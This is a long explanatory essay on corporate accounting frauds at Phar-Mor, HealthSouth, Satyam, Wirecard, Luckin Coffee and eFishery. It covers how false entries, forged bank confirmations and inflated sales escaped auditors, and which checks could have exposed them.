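An auditor who wrote to Phar-Mor's suppliers could have learned that the company was months behind on its bills. That would have shown a shortage of cash, but fast-growing companies often run short of cash for honest reasons. Corporate Partners, a New York investment firm, planned to have its own accountants check the books before it invested. It invested $200 million in 1991, and Phar-Mor used much of the money to pay overdue bills.

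The chief executive, David Shapira, had an even better chance to find the fraud. In November 1990 a secretary mistakenly faxed him the real figures. Finn told him they were preliminary and needed adjusting, and Shapira apparently accepted this.

The fraud ended because Monus had also taken more than $10 million from Phar-Mor to support a basketball league he had founded. A travel agent received a Phar-Mor cheque for the league's expenses and showed it to her landlord, a Phar-Mor investor, who told Shapira. Shapira asked to see the cheque registers. Finn wanted Anderson to change the names on the cheques, but Anderson refused, and Finn and Cherelstein went to a lawyer. Anderson then showed Coopers what it had missed in four years of audits. Monus's first trial ended with a hung jury, but he was later found guilty on all 109 counts (Kennedy, 1997, *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee,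 v. Michael I. Monus, Defendant-appellant*).

### The verdict against Coopers

Investors, lenders and Phar-Mor itself sued Coopers. After a five-month trial, a jury found in February 1996 that Coopers had committed fraud against a group of investors by recklessly claiming that its audits met professional standards. That June, in *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand*, the trial judge (Ziegler, 1996) threw out the claims based on the accounts for 1984 to 1986 because the investors had not proved those accounts materially wrong. He let the claims for 1987 onwards stand, and held that the jury had enough evidence to find that proper audits would have uncovered the fraud.

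Coopers' lawyer David McLean argued in the documentary that an accountant is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and that it is very hard to get around senior managers who set out to fool the auditors. At the trial, Coopers' witnesses testified that a proper audit will not necessarily detect fraud by managers who work together. This is true, and the PCAOB accepts it too, but it is a poor defence for letting a client know which four stores the auditor will visit. One dishonest manager with that list could have kept false entries out of those stores without anyone's help.

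The verdict does not settle what a proper audit would have found. Ziegler called it "an exceedingly close question" whether the investors had met the higher standard of proof for their state-law claims. He also said he could not overturn the jury's verdict merely because he might have decided differently.

### HealthSouth's contractual adjustments

HealthSouth had more than 1,800 sites and reported revenue of $4 billion for 2001. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, HealthSouth's founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, told his officers to "fix it" whenever earnings fell short of Wall Street's forecasts. Senior accountants then held what they called "family meetings" to decide which false entries to make.

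Many of these entries changed an account called the contractual adjustment. American clinics and hospitals bill patients at list prices, but insurers pay less. The adjustment is the difference, which the company subtracts from its billings to get its revenue. Suppose a clinic lists a therapy session at $200 and the insurer will pay $110. The correct adjustment is $90. If the clinic records $77 instead, it reports revenue of $123, about 12 percent too much, without inventing a patient or a bill.

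The company has to estimate these adjustments, so they leave a limited paper trail. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth's accountants chose the account because this makes it harder for auditors to verify than ordinary revenue. Once the insurers have paid, however, an auditor can compare the payments with what the company said it expected.

The accountants also had to record the other side of each entry. From 1999 at the latest, they matched the extra revenue with invented property and equipment. Adding it to the money that insurers owed would have made the unpaid amounts pile up. A cash flow statement prepared from such books would falsely show HealthSouth collecting the money and spending it on equipment. Tests for profit without cash, such as the accruals input of the M-score, could therefore miss much of the fraud.

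### False assets below the auditors' threshold

The accountants spread the false assets across many sites under the label "AP Summary". They varied the amounts between sites, because equal amounts would have looked suspicious, and passed them through several intermediate entries to make them harder to trace. The SEC also alleged that they knew the auditor, Ernst & Young, questioned additions at a site only above a certain dollar amount, and that they kept the false additions below it.

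The complaint does not give the amount. The $5,000 figure comes from Michael Vines, who worked in the fixed-asset department and testified to Congress in October 2003 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 1*, 2004). He described a related method in which his supervisor, Kathy Edwards, had him move genuine expenses of $500 to just under $5,000 into asset accounts. He said the auditors paid no attention to items below $5,000.

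The SEC probably had in mind a limit for "AP Summary" that was higher than $5,000 or applied differently. By the third quarter of 2002 the false assets came to about $800 million, or nearly $30,000 per site per quarter if spread evenly over 1,800 sites and the 15 quarters since the start of 1999. To keep each false addition under $5,000, the accountants would have needed about six at every site every quarter.

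If the auditors questioned an asset, the staff could produce evidence for it. Vines testified that Edwards once searched the payment records for an invoice of about the right amount, scanned it and changed the details, so that an invoice for a real asset in Massachusetts supported a false one in Kansas. When the auditors asked for a site's asset ledger, the staff printed a new version that replaced "AP Summary" with the name of an asset the site did not have.

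Greg Walden, a congressman from Oregon, asked Vines how the auditors could have missed more than a billion dollars moving from expenses to assets. Vines replied that they were looking at individual costs instead of overall costs. Moving a billion dollars in amounts below $5,000 would take at least 200,000 items, so an auditor who added up the small additions each year might well have seen a sharp rise. Auditors save a lot of work by skipping items below a threshold, but they also need to check the total of those items.

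### The size of the overstatement

The SEC's first figures covered HealthSouth's profit before tax and minority interests (the shares of profit that belong to outside owners of its subsidiaries).

| Period | Actual | Reported | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $191 million loss | $230 million | $421 million |
| 2000 | $194 million | $559 million | $365 million |
| 2001 | $9 million | $434 million | $425 million |
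| First half of 2002 | $157 million | $340 million | $183 million |

These add up to about $1.4 billion. In *Richard M. Scrushy*, the SEC later put the overstatement of revenue at more than $2.6 billion for a longer period, from the second quarter of 1996 to the third quarter of 2002. Scrushy's indictment in November 2003 put it at $2.7 billion. In BLB&G's *Joint Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, lawyers for the investors used a slightly different measure, the reported net income that investors could no longer rely on, and put it at more than $2.8 billion. The company had claimed over $1.5 billion in accumulated profits by the end of 2002, but it had lost money over its whole history.

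### Equipment, cash and billing records

HealthSouth's accountants had made profits match the forecasts, assets match profits and invoices match assets, but they couldn't put the equipment in the clinics. The false assets averaged about $440,000 per site, so an auditor who took the asset lists to a few clinics and asked to see the largest items might have found the fraud quickly.

Scrushy was already paying Ernst & Young to visit the clinics for "Pristine Audits", which used a 50-point checklist that covered tidiness and the volume of the music. James Greenwood, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearings, said the firm earned more from these visits than from auditing the accounts (the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 2* (2004)).

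HealthSouth's internal auditors checked the clinics' accounts, but by 1999 there were about ten of them for 1,800 sites. They had no access to the corporate books, where they could have seen what headquarters did with the clinics' figures. Diana Henze, who combined the figures each quarter, saw the changes. After senior accountants met behind closed doors, staff would reopen the books and earnings would rise to the level Wall Street expected. She could not remember earnings ever going down. In 1999 she reported this to the compliance department, which could not see the supporting documents, and a senior executive closed the case.

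Checking the cash balance could have exposed part of the fraud. The indictment alleged that HealthSouth had overstated its cash by $370 million, and bank confirmations should reveal such an overstatement if they reach a real bank and come back unaltered.

The closest thing to a test against operating data came in late 2002. That August, HealthSouth announced that a change in Medicare billing rules would cut its annual earnings by $175 million. The SEC alleged that the announcement was mainly meant to lower Wall Street's expectations, so that the company would need fewer false entries in future. Martin Cohen of FTI Consulting, working for a law firm that the board had hired, checked the claimed effect against billing records from a sample of clinics. HealthSouth had told investors that the change cost it $23 million of revenue in the third quarter. Cohen's sample suggested a loss of at most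 about $7.5 million, and more likely $2 million to $4 million. He asked HealthSouth to explain the difference and never got an answer.

Cohen's draft estimate for a full year was $101 million to $227 million, a range that included the announced $175 million. So the billing data contradicted the quarterly claim but not the annual one, mainly because nobody knew how private insurers would respond to the new rules. Cohen was also testing the cover story, not the profits of earlier years.

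An auditor could have predicted HealthSouth's revenue by multiplying the number of patient visits by what insurers actually paid. Brazel and colleagues made a similar comparison between revenue and operating measures. If all of the false profit in 2001 had come from revenue, reported revenue would have been about 12 percent higher than the prediction. But this test works only if the visit counts are genuine, and HealthSouth kept those records as well.

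### Ernst & Young's response

Vines left HealthSouth in May 2002 and emailed Ernst & Young about severe problems with the accounting, naming the accounts involved. The email reached James Lamphron, the partner in charge of the audit, on 1 July. Lamphron called HealthSouth the next day and told its controller, Weston Smith, who later pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Lamphron let HealthSouth investigate first, and the company told him that it had fired Vines for misconduct. Ernst & Young then checked entries from lists that HealthSouth provided. Lamphron contacted Vines only after reporting his findings to the audit committee's chairman.

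Lamphron said that auditing standards required him to inform managers above the level of the alleged fraud, but his account does not explain why he did not speak to Vines first or get the entries from a source outside the accused managers' control.

He told Congress that his team had done solid audits, and that another question would only have produced "another lie, another fake document". He was probably right about anything HealthSouth could print, but not about the missing equipment or insurers' own records of what they had paid. HealthSouth later blamed Ernst & Young for failing to detect the fraud, but the Alabama Supreme Court ruled against the company, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Court Rules Against HealthSouth In Auditor Dispute* (2014).

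The fraud ended when insiders went to the authorities. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made senior executives personally certify their company's accounts, and Greenwood said this had reportedly led at least one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs to go to the Justice Department. Bill Owens, one of five people who had held that job, secretly recorded conversations with Scrushy before the FBI raided the headquarters in 2003.

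### How far to trust the insiders

Much of the evidence about how staff avoided the auditors' tests comes from people who hoped for lighter treatment. Anderson escaped prosecution by cooperating. Finn was the government's chief witness against Monus and received 33 months in prison. *Former HealthSouth CFO Settles with SEC* (2006) reports that Owens received five years despite cooperating and still hoped for a shorter sentence.

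All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs blamed Scrushy, though they had a strong motive to say that someone else had given the orders. In 2005 a jury acquitted him of all 36 criminal charges. He later settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million.

They had less to gain by inventing details about the auditors. Admitting that they had designed entries to avoid an audit made their own conduct look more deliberate, although it also let them share some of the blame with auditors who were easy to fool. Some of the Phar-Mor evidence also predates any deal with prosecutors. In April 1992 Cherelstein secretly taped a meeting at which Anderson warned that the audit was approaching and that he would have to hide the problems from the auditors. Monus replied that they had to get through it.

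The $5,000 threshold is less certain, since the evidence for it comes largely from Vines, who never dealt with the auditors directly. The SEC also accused Owens of directing staff to make entries designed to avoid the auditors' notice, and he settled without admitting or denying the accusation, according to *Former HealthSouth CFO Settles with SEC*.

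## Satyam and Wirecard: invented cash supported by forged bank documents

An auditor who doubts a company's cash records can check them with its bank. In a proper confirmation, the auditor chooses the accounts, finds the bank's address independently, sends the request and receives the reply directly. The company only authorizes the bank to reply. If the company takes over any of the other steps, it can forge the reply, as Equity Funding did when it diverted a letter its auditors had addressed to a bank.

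Satyam reported about $1 billion of cash that did not exist, and Wirecard reported €1.9 billion. Their auditors, from two of the world's largest accounting networks, had letters that appeared to confirm that the money existed.

### One quarter at Satyam

Satyam, based in Hyderabad, ran software and office systems for foreign companies. On 7 January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, resigned and confessed to the fraud in a letter to the board. The table shows his figures for one quarter, as printed in Business Standard's *'I am subjecting myself to the laws of the land'*. The costs are his revenue figures minus his profit figures.

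| July to September 2008, billion rupees | Reported | Actual | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27.00 | 21.12 | 5.88 |
| Operating costs | 20.51 | 20.51 | 0 |
| Operating profit | 6.49 | 0.61 | 5.88 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 24% | 3% | |

Satyam invented sales that quarter but no costs, so every false rupee of revenue was also a rupee of profit. If *F* is the false revenue in billions of rupees, then

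reported margin = (0.61 + *F*) / (21.12 + *F*)

With *F* at 5.88, the margin rises from 3 to 24 percent, because revenue is overstated by only 28 percent while profit is more than ten times the true figure.

Satyam reported a margin of 24 percent when the true figure was 3 percent. Other large Indian outsourcing companies also reported healthy margins, so an auditor who compared Satyam with its industry would have found 24 percent unremarkable and 3 percent much stranger.

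Comparing revenue with operating data might not have worked well either. In *Satyam chairman Ramalinga Raju's letter*, Raju (2009) wrote that the company had to carry extra resources and assets to justify its reported level of business, which raised its real costs. These extra costs accounted for part of the gap between the real and reported margins.

### How Satyam's false records supported each other

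Each false sale started with an invoice. The Progressive Accountant, a trade publication, reported more than 6,000 phony invoices in Satyam's ledgers. An invoice adds to revenue and to receivables, the money customers owe. If nobody pays, receivables grow much faster than sales, which is one of the signs the M-score measures. Satyam's staff avoided this by forging bank statements that showed customers paying. The false amount then moved from receivables to cash.

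As a result, receivables looked normal. Reported receivables at the end of September 2008 were 26.51 billion rupees, of which 4.90 billion was false. This equaled about 90 days of reported sales. Without the false amounts in receivables and sales, it would have been about 94 days, so the fraud made customers appear to pay slightly faster.

The false cash also hid the false profit from tests of accruals. In that quarter, Satyam's invented profit and invented cash were each 5.88 billion rupees. This may be one reason its M-score for 2008 was just below the cutoff.

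A company with large deposits should earn interest on them, so Satyam also invented interest. Raju admitted to 3.76 billion rupees of false interest, which the company had recorded as earned but not yet received. That is about 7.5 percent of the false cash, a believable rate for Indian deposits if the interest covered roughly a year. An auditor who predicted interest from the cash balance could have found that the prediction matched the recorded amount.

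By then 50.4 billion of the 53.6 billion rupees of cash in the books did not exist. In December 2008 Satyam announced that it would buy two property and construction companies linked to Raju's family for $1.6 billion, but investors objected and it dropped the plan within a day. In his letter, Raju called the deal a last attempt to replace the fictitious assets with real ones. He had hoped that the sellers could wait for their money.

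### Confirmations sent and returned by Satyam's managers

A genuine letter from each bank would have contradicted all of these records. Satyam's auditors were Indian members of the PricewaterhouseCoopers network, known together as PW India. The PCAOB (2011) found that two of the firms had relied on Satyam's managers to send the confirmation requests to the banks and return the purported replies. This violated the PCAOB's rules and departed from the firms' own audit plan.

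According to the SEC (2011), staff throughout PW India, not just those auditing Satyam, "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients and rarely followed up with the banks. Most clients' cash presumably did exist, so the confirmations would usually have shown correct balances and given nobody a reason to change the practice. PW India's quality reviews failed to detect the practice for years.

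The SEC's order also mentions that some banks did send confirmations to the auditors, according to TaxGuru. The auditors could have compared those replies with the ones from management.

The auditors could also have compared Satyam's monthly bank statements with its daily ones without contacting anyone. India's markets regulator, SEBI, accused the firm of accepting the monthly statements even though they did not match the daily ones, according to BloombergQuint's *Price Waterhouse ‘Confident’ Of Getting Stay On SEBI Order* (2018). In 2018 SEBI barred the network's Indian firms from auditing listed companies for two years, but an appeal tribunal overturned the ban in 2019.

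PW India paid $7.5 million to settle with the two American regulators and pointed out that neither had found intentional wrongdoing by its staff (Governance Now's *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India* (2011)). But the fraud didn't require the auditors' cooperation as long as Satyam's managers carried the letters.

### Wirecard's third-party business

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence of its own, it claimed that three partner companies, based in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, handled the payments for customers it sent them.

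Wirecard recorded the customers' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost. The partners owed it the difference. According to the *Financial Times*, the three partners accounted for just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95 percent of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

Most of this profit never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. Wirecard had agreed to cover the partners' losses, for example when customers reversed their payments, and it said the partners' money stayed in escrow as security. In escrow, a trustee holds money for others until they meet certain conditions. The arrangement gave Wirecard a commercial reason for leaving its cash in Asia under somebody else's name.

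In 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents that named 34 customers of the Dubai partner. When its reporters checked, 15 of the companies said they had never heard of the partner, and eight had closed before the period in which they supposedly produced revenue. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of customers, each containing hundreds of real merchants.

### What KPMG could not verify

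In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate the newspaper's allegations. KPMG could neither confirm nor rule out the third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018, according to its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020). The partners had not cooperated fully, and Wirecard delivered some documents months late, almost all of them as electronic copies.

About €1 billion had supposedly gone into the trustee's accounts in those three years. KPMG asked for bank statements for the accounts but never received any. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, around the time KPMG started work, and no longer answered requests. The only evidence for the deposits was a set of letters from the trustee, which gave quarterly totals but no individual payments.

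KPMG found no differences between these letters and Wirecard's books. However, Wirecard had adjusted its books each quarter to match the total that the trustee reported in the letters, so the comparison was circular. The deposits also grew broadly in line with the partners' revenue, but both sets of figures came from Wirecard's accounts.

Some payments did have bank statements behind them, but the statements came from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned. The partners had apparently paid €85 million into accounts there, about 8 percent of the total. Even when a statement correctly records a payment's arrival, other documents can misrepresent its origin. *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022), a press report reposted by Media Dragon, describes forged papers about €50 million that Wirecard received in 2018, purportedly from one of the trustee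 accounts. The accountant, Stephan von Erffa, had denied any part in the wider fraud.

Other evidence appeared shortly before the investigation ended. Wirecard had told KPMG that nobody kept formal minutes of its meetings with the partners before 2018, but on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of the report, Wirecard's auditor Ernst & Young (EY) supplied minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG received a batch of pricing agreements with the partners on 22 April, too late to check whether they were authentic.

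### Two hundred million matching records

Wirecard could not produce the original transactions for 2016 to 2018. By December 2019 it had moved the third-party business to its own platform, and it supplied more than 200 million records for that month. KPMG compared these with the partners' statements for the month, and the totals differed by at most 0.017 percent. KPMG also examined the distribution of payment amounts, looked for unusually large payments, and checked which fields were empty. It found no significant reason to doubt the data.

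A statement calculated from transactions normally matches them closely, so the small difference wasn't suspicious in itself. But someone who invented the transactions could have added them up to produce the statements. The judges in the criminal trial have since found no sign that the third-party business existed. If they are right, KPMG had been testing a very large, internally consistent set of records of transactions that never happened.

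KPMG warned that this work was unfinished. It still planned to match the December figures to payments into the trustee accounts and to ask a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions. Either test would have been much harder to pass than the comparison of totals, provided KPMG found the merchants' contact details itself.

Wirecard nevertheless claimed success in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review*, published on 3 May 2020, which called the revenue for 2016 to 2018 "verified" by the standards of an ordinary audit. The company cited contracts, invoices, and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that EY had warned Wirecard that KPMG's report lacked context and could lead to wrong conclusions.

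### What the banks answered

A second trustee had taken over the money at the end of 2019 and supposedly moved it to two other banks. KPMG received copies of statements for four accounts in the new trustee's name, but none of the statements mentioned Wirecard. In mid-March 2020, letters from the two banks to EY did name Wirecard companies as the owners of the money.

The letters and the statements for one of the banks differed by €1,000 on each account. Wirecard's side said that the trustee had put in €1,000 of its own to open each account, and that the bank had left this out of the amount belonging to Wirecard. This was plausible, but it only reconciled two documents that could both be false.

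KPMG also visited the banks in person. On 4 March, an employee at a branch of one bank told the investigators that the bank held the money for Wirecard. KPMG still wanted a written reply from the department at each bank that normally handles such inquiries, but it had received neither reply by the time it finished its report. The explanation given was the coronavirus pandemic.

In June 2020, EY contacted the headquarters of BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands in the Philippines. Both banks replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. BDO said that one of its own marketing officers appeared to have fabricated a certificate. According to the European markets authority ESMA, Wirecard announced on 22 June that the €1.9 billion was missing. The company filed for insolvency three days later.

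### Evidence from an outsider and evidence about one

Much of the evidence in the two cases carried a bank's name. The table shows how it reached the people checking it.

| Evidence | Bank it referred to | How the checkers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Satyam's cash confirmations | Satyam's banks | Satyam's managers sent the requests and returned the replies |
| Trustee's letters, 2016–2018 | The first trustee's bank | The trustee wrote them, with no bank statements attached |
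| Statement about Wirecard's money, 4 March 2020 | One of the two new banks | A branch employee told KPMG |
| Letters to EY, March 2020 | The two new banks | EY passed scans to KPMG, which could not yet judge their reliability |
| Replies in June 2020 | The two new banks | Headquarters answered EY's inquiry |

Only the evidence in the last row came from the bank through a route the company did not control. A letterhead is easy to copy, so a forged bank letter is hardly better evidence than the company's own ledger. It may be worse in practice, because auditors give outside evidence more weight and may stop looking once they have it.

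An auditor who asks a bank directly to confirm a balance still needs some help from the company, because banks generally won't disclose it without the account holder's permission. At Wirecard the account holder was the trustee, which could block the request by not replying. An auditor who gets no answer can treat that as a reason not to approve the accounts, and EY eventually refused to approve Wirecard's accounts for 2019.

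The person who replies also has to be independent. Trustee letters sent straight to EY would still have been unreliable if the trustee was helping Wirecard. KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed either trustee's reliability before hiring it. Even a genuine bank employee can lie, as the BDO certificate suggests. A central department is safer than a branch contact because it works from the bank's own records, and a fraudster would have to find an accomplice there as well.

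The *Financial Times* had used a simpler version of the same test when it contacted the supposed customers. The results were less conclusive than the banks' replies because Wirecard could claim that the names were only labels. But when KPMG asked which real companies the labels represented in 2016 to 2018, it never received a list. For 2019 it received a list of 33 companies and found 32 of them in official registers. This showed that those companies existed, but not that they had ever processed a payment through Wirecard's partner.

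### EY and the courts

In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, concluded that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies. EY had argued since June 2020 that the fraud was an elaborate deception involving parties in several countries, and that even extensive audit procedures may not uncover such collusion.

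EY's argument has some force for the years when the first trustee held the accounts, because that trustee could have refused to let its bank answer. But EY had approved the accounts up to 2018, and a refusal in any of those years would itself have been a warning. An accountant appointed to investigate the case could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts a clean opinion, and suspected "serious failings", according to a court ruling printed in WPK Magazin (2026).

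The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, began in Munich in December 2022. His co-defendants are von Erffa and Oliver Bellenhaus, who has confirmed the main charges as a witness for the prosecution. Braun denies guilt and says the third-party business was real, but that others, led by the fugitive executive Jan Marsalek, diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge called this theory speculation and said the court had found no indication of either the business or the theft (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*). The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

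Investors have mostly pursued EY because it can still pay. They wanted to include it in a model case, a German procedure that settles common questions for thousands of investors at once. A Bavarian court refused in February 2025, and *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) reported in October that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had upheld that decision. The procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and the Bavarian court reasoned that Wirecard's executives, not EY, had published the accounts and the accompanying audit opinions.

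The ruling does not clear EY, since investors can still sue separately over breaches of its duties as an auditor. Their lawyers welcomed the decision because they can now try to restart lawsuits that courts had suspended (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026)). The Federal Court also held that a lower court should not have suspended a lender's claim against the auditor, according to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026). Shareholders can expect little from Wirecard itself, because they will be paid only if money remains after the ordinary creditors have been paid in full (Reiter and Kleinmann, *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate* (2026)).

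## Luckin Coffee and eFishery: sales and costs inflated together

Satyam's managers invented sales without costs, and needed about $1 billion of false cash to account for the profit. A company that also invents costs needs much less false cash, and its profit margin stays believable. Managers invented both sales and costs at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain of coffee shops, and apparently at eFishery, an Indonesian company that supplied fish and shrimp farmers. In both cases, counting customers or machines revealed more than ratios would have.

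### How false costs keep the margin steady

Take an imaginary company with sales of $100 million and a profit of $5 million. Its managers want to report sales of $140 million.

| Millions of dollars | Real figures | False sales only | False sales and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Cost of goods | 60 | 60 | 84 |
| Other costs | 35 | 35 | 49 |
| Profit | 5 | 45 | 7 |
| Profit as a share of sales | 5% | 32% | 5% |
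| Cost of goods as a share of sales | 60% | 43% | 60% |

In the middle column, profit has risen ninefold and the goods seem to have become much cheaper. An auditor who predicted the cost of goods from sales would expect $84 million and find $60 million. In the last column the managers have raised every line by 40 percent, so the ratios are the same as before. To hold the margin steady they need

false costs = false sales × (1 − real profit margin)

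which here is $40 million × 0.95, or $38 million.

The false costs also reduce the amount of nonexistent cash on the balance sheet. If the company claims to have settled everything in cash, false sales alone leave it reporting $40 million that it doesn't have. With the matching false costs, that amount falls to $2 million.

Managers who inflate sales and costs together add little to reported profit, but they add to reported growth, which may matter more to investors in a young company. The false growth would raise the company's M-score, but no more than real growth of the same size would.

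The managers can even arrange genuine bank records. In what accountants call round-tripping, the company pays a friendly supplier for goods that never arrive, the supplier passes the money to a friendly customer, and the customer sends it back as payment for a sale. A bank would truthfully confirm every payment, and the company can repeat the cycle many times with the same few million dollars.

### Luckin's vouchers, expenses and database

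Luckin was founded in 2017, listed on Nasdaq in May 2019 and reported 4,507 shops of its own by the end of that year. In December 2020 the SEC accused it of using three purchasing schemes to fabricate more than $300 million of retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020. The buyers were related parties, meaning people or companies with ties to Luckin or its managers. According to QSR Magazine, the *Wall Street Journal* found that Luckin had sold vouchers for tens of millions of cups of coffee, some of them to companies tied to its chairman, Charles Lu.

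The SEC also alleged that employees inflated expenses by more than $190 million to conceal the false sales. The complaint, quoted in NYU SEED's *SEC v. Luckin Coffee, Inc* (2020), put those sales at 2.12 billion yuan, or about $311 million. The false costs therefore offset about 60 percent of the false sales and left roughly $120 million of false profit, which made Luckin's losses look smaller. Bray reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the company had understated its net loss by as much as 34 percent.

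Luckin was losing money, so inflating sales and costs in proportion would have increased its reported loss. According to the SEC, the company wanted to show rapid growth and rising profitability at the same time. Its employees therefore inflated costs proportionally less than sales.

Employees also created a false operations database and altered bank records, so comparing revenue with operating data, as Brazel and colleagues did, might have revealed nothing. Luckin's reported sales per shop rose from 244 items a day in the first quarter of 2019 to 444 in the third. Rappler reported that, according to the complaint, employees used the database and bank records to hide the scheme from Luckin's own finance department. Staff there could have unknowingly given an auditor false figures.

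### Counting customers in 620 shops

On 31 January 2020, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, published an anonymous 89-page study of Luckin Coffee. The firm's head, Carson Block, declined to say who had produced it, according to The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020).

For the study *Luckin Coffee* (2020), 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers watched Luckin's shops and filmed the customers from opening to closing. They collected 11,260 hours of usable video from 620 shops in 38 cities, covering 981 store-days (one shop for one day). The researchers lost another 851 store-days, or 46 percent of their attempts, to equipment failures, shop staff who asked the observers to leave, and a rule excluding any day with more than ten minutes of video missing.

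The observers counted an average of 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 at weekends. Some shops closed for part of the weekend, so the average shop opened on 1.79 weekend days. The daily average over a week was therefore

(5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) / 7 = 230 orders

The researchers also gathered 25,843 customer receipts, which averaged 1.14 items per order. From this they calculated sales of 263 items per shop per day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, and its sales forecast for the fourth implied 483 to 506. The researchers concluded that Luckin had inflated items sold per shop per day by at least 69 percent in the third quarter and 88 percent in the fourth.

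Those percentages are less reliable than the count. The observers counted customers only in the fourth quarter, so the 69 percent figure compares that quarter's customers with another quarter's reported sales. The 88 percent figure uses a forecast because Luckin had not yet reported its results.

The gap was too large for these problems to explain easily. Even if daily orders per store had a standard deviation of 200, the average over 981 store-days would probably be within about 13 orders of the true figure. Orders in the second quarter had contained 1.38 items on average, and using that number instead of 1.14 raises the estimate to only 317 items a day.

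If anything, the sample probably favoured Luckin. Shops that had opened by May 2019 made up 77 percent of the successful store-days but 59 percent of the chain, and older shops have had more time to find customers. Observers with cameras are also easier to notice in a quiet shop, so the days lost when staff asked them to leave may have been slower than average.

The receipts suggested that Luckin had also overstated its average price, by 12.3 percent. At the lower price of about 10 yuan, an average of 4,094 shops each selling 263 items a day would bring in just under 1 billion yuan over the fourth quarter. Luckin had forecast 2.1 to 2.2 billion. The difference is a little over half the false sales that the SEC later alleged for the whole scheme, which seems plausible if the fraud was growing.

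The SEC's percentages are harder to compare with the study's. According to CFO Dive, the SEC alleged in its complaint that Luckin overstated revenue by 28 percent for the period ending in June 2019 and 45 percent for the period ending in September. The study's count and prices imply an overstatement of about 90 percent for the third quarter. But if the SEC meant that 45 percent of the reported revenue was false, reported revenue was about 82 percent above the real figure, which is close to the study's estimate.

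The researchers also used an outside firm's tracking of advertisements to estimate that Luckin had overstated its third-quarter advertising expenses by more than 150 percent. They suggested that the money might have returned to the company as sales. This was a guess, but it was a good reason to examine sales and costs together.

### Luckin's denial and its auditor

Luckin replied on 3 February that its data were "real and authentic" (Yicai Global, *Luckin Coffee Denies Fraud But Shares Slide Further Amid Short Selling*). In a statement, it called the study's method "flawed" and its evidence "unsubstantiated" (MarketWatch, *Luckin Coffee 'stands by its business model' after anonymous report alleges fraud*). Citron Research, another short seller, defended the company (Ding, 2020, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*).

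Investors had reason to be wary of an anonymous study published by a firm that stood to gain from it, but they could check it by repeating the count at a few shops. The researchers also pointed out that each shop had eight security cameras, so an investor or auditor could ask for random samples of the video and compare them with the recorded orders.

In early April, Luckin said that a special audit led by its auditor, Ernst & Young, had found false sales. The company blamed its chief operating officer, Liu Jian, and other staff for fabricating up to 2.2 billion yuan, according to SHINE's *Luckin Coffee to pay US$180m penalty to settle accounting fraud charges*.

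The scheme started in April 2019, so the audit of that year's accounts was the first full-year audit that could have caught it. Ernst & Young found it about two months after the study had publicly pointed to it. Luckin raised more than $864 million from investors during the scheme. US regulators could not easily check the auditor's work, because China routinely denied them access to accounting documents kept there. Luckin left Nasdaq in mid-2020 and agreed to pay $180 million to settle the SEC's case.

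### eFishery's two sets of accounts

eFishery sold feed to fish and shrimp farmers, bought their harvest, and supplied "smart" feeding machines that collected data from the ponds. Investors valued it at $1.4 billion in 2023.

A whistleblower told an eFishery board member in 2024 that the accounts were wrong. That December the board hired FTI Consulting, which interviewed more than 20 staff and reviewed the accounts and WhatsApp and Slack messages. The figures below come from FTI's draft report, which Bloomberg obtained in January 2025 (printed in The Edge Malaysia's *SoftBank-backed fish startup allegedly faked most of its sales*). The costs are revenue minus profit.

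| January to September 2024, millions of dollars | Given to investors | FTI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 752 | 157 | 595 |
| Costs | 736 | 192 | 544 |
| Profit | 16 | −35 | 51 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 2% | −23% | |

On these figures, eFishery added about 91 cents of false costs for every dollar of false revenue. If it had reported the false revenue with its real costs, its profit would have been $560 million, or 74 percent of revenue. That would have been implausible for a company trading fish and feed, but the 2 percent margin it reported looked ordinary.

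The Fish Site's *Details of eFishery allegations emerge*, citing a report by DealStreetAsia, describes how the fraud allegedly developed. From 2018, the founder, Gibran Huzaifah, kept one set of accounts for internal use and another for outsiders, and that year he inflated revenue by 20 to 25 percent to attract investors. In January 2022 he set up five companies to pass money around for false transactions. He also overstated spending on equipment, which helped explain why the company's cash was falling while it reported profits. By 2024 the reported revenue was nearly five times the real figure.

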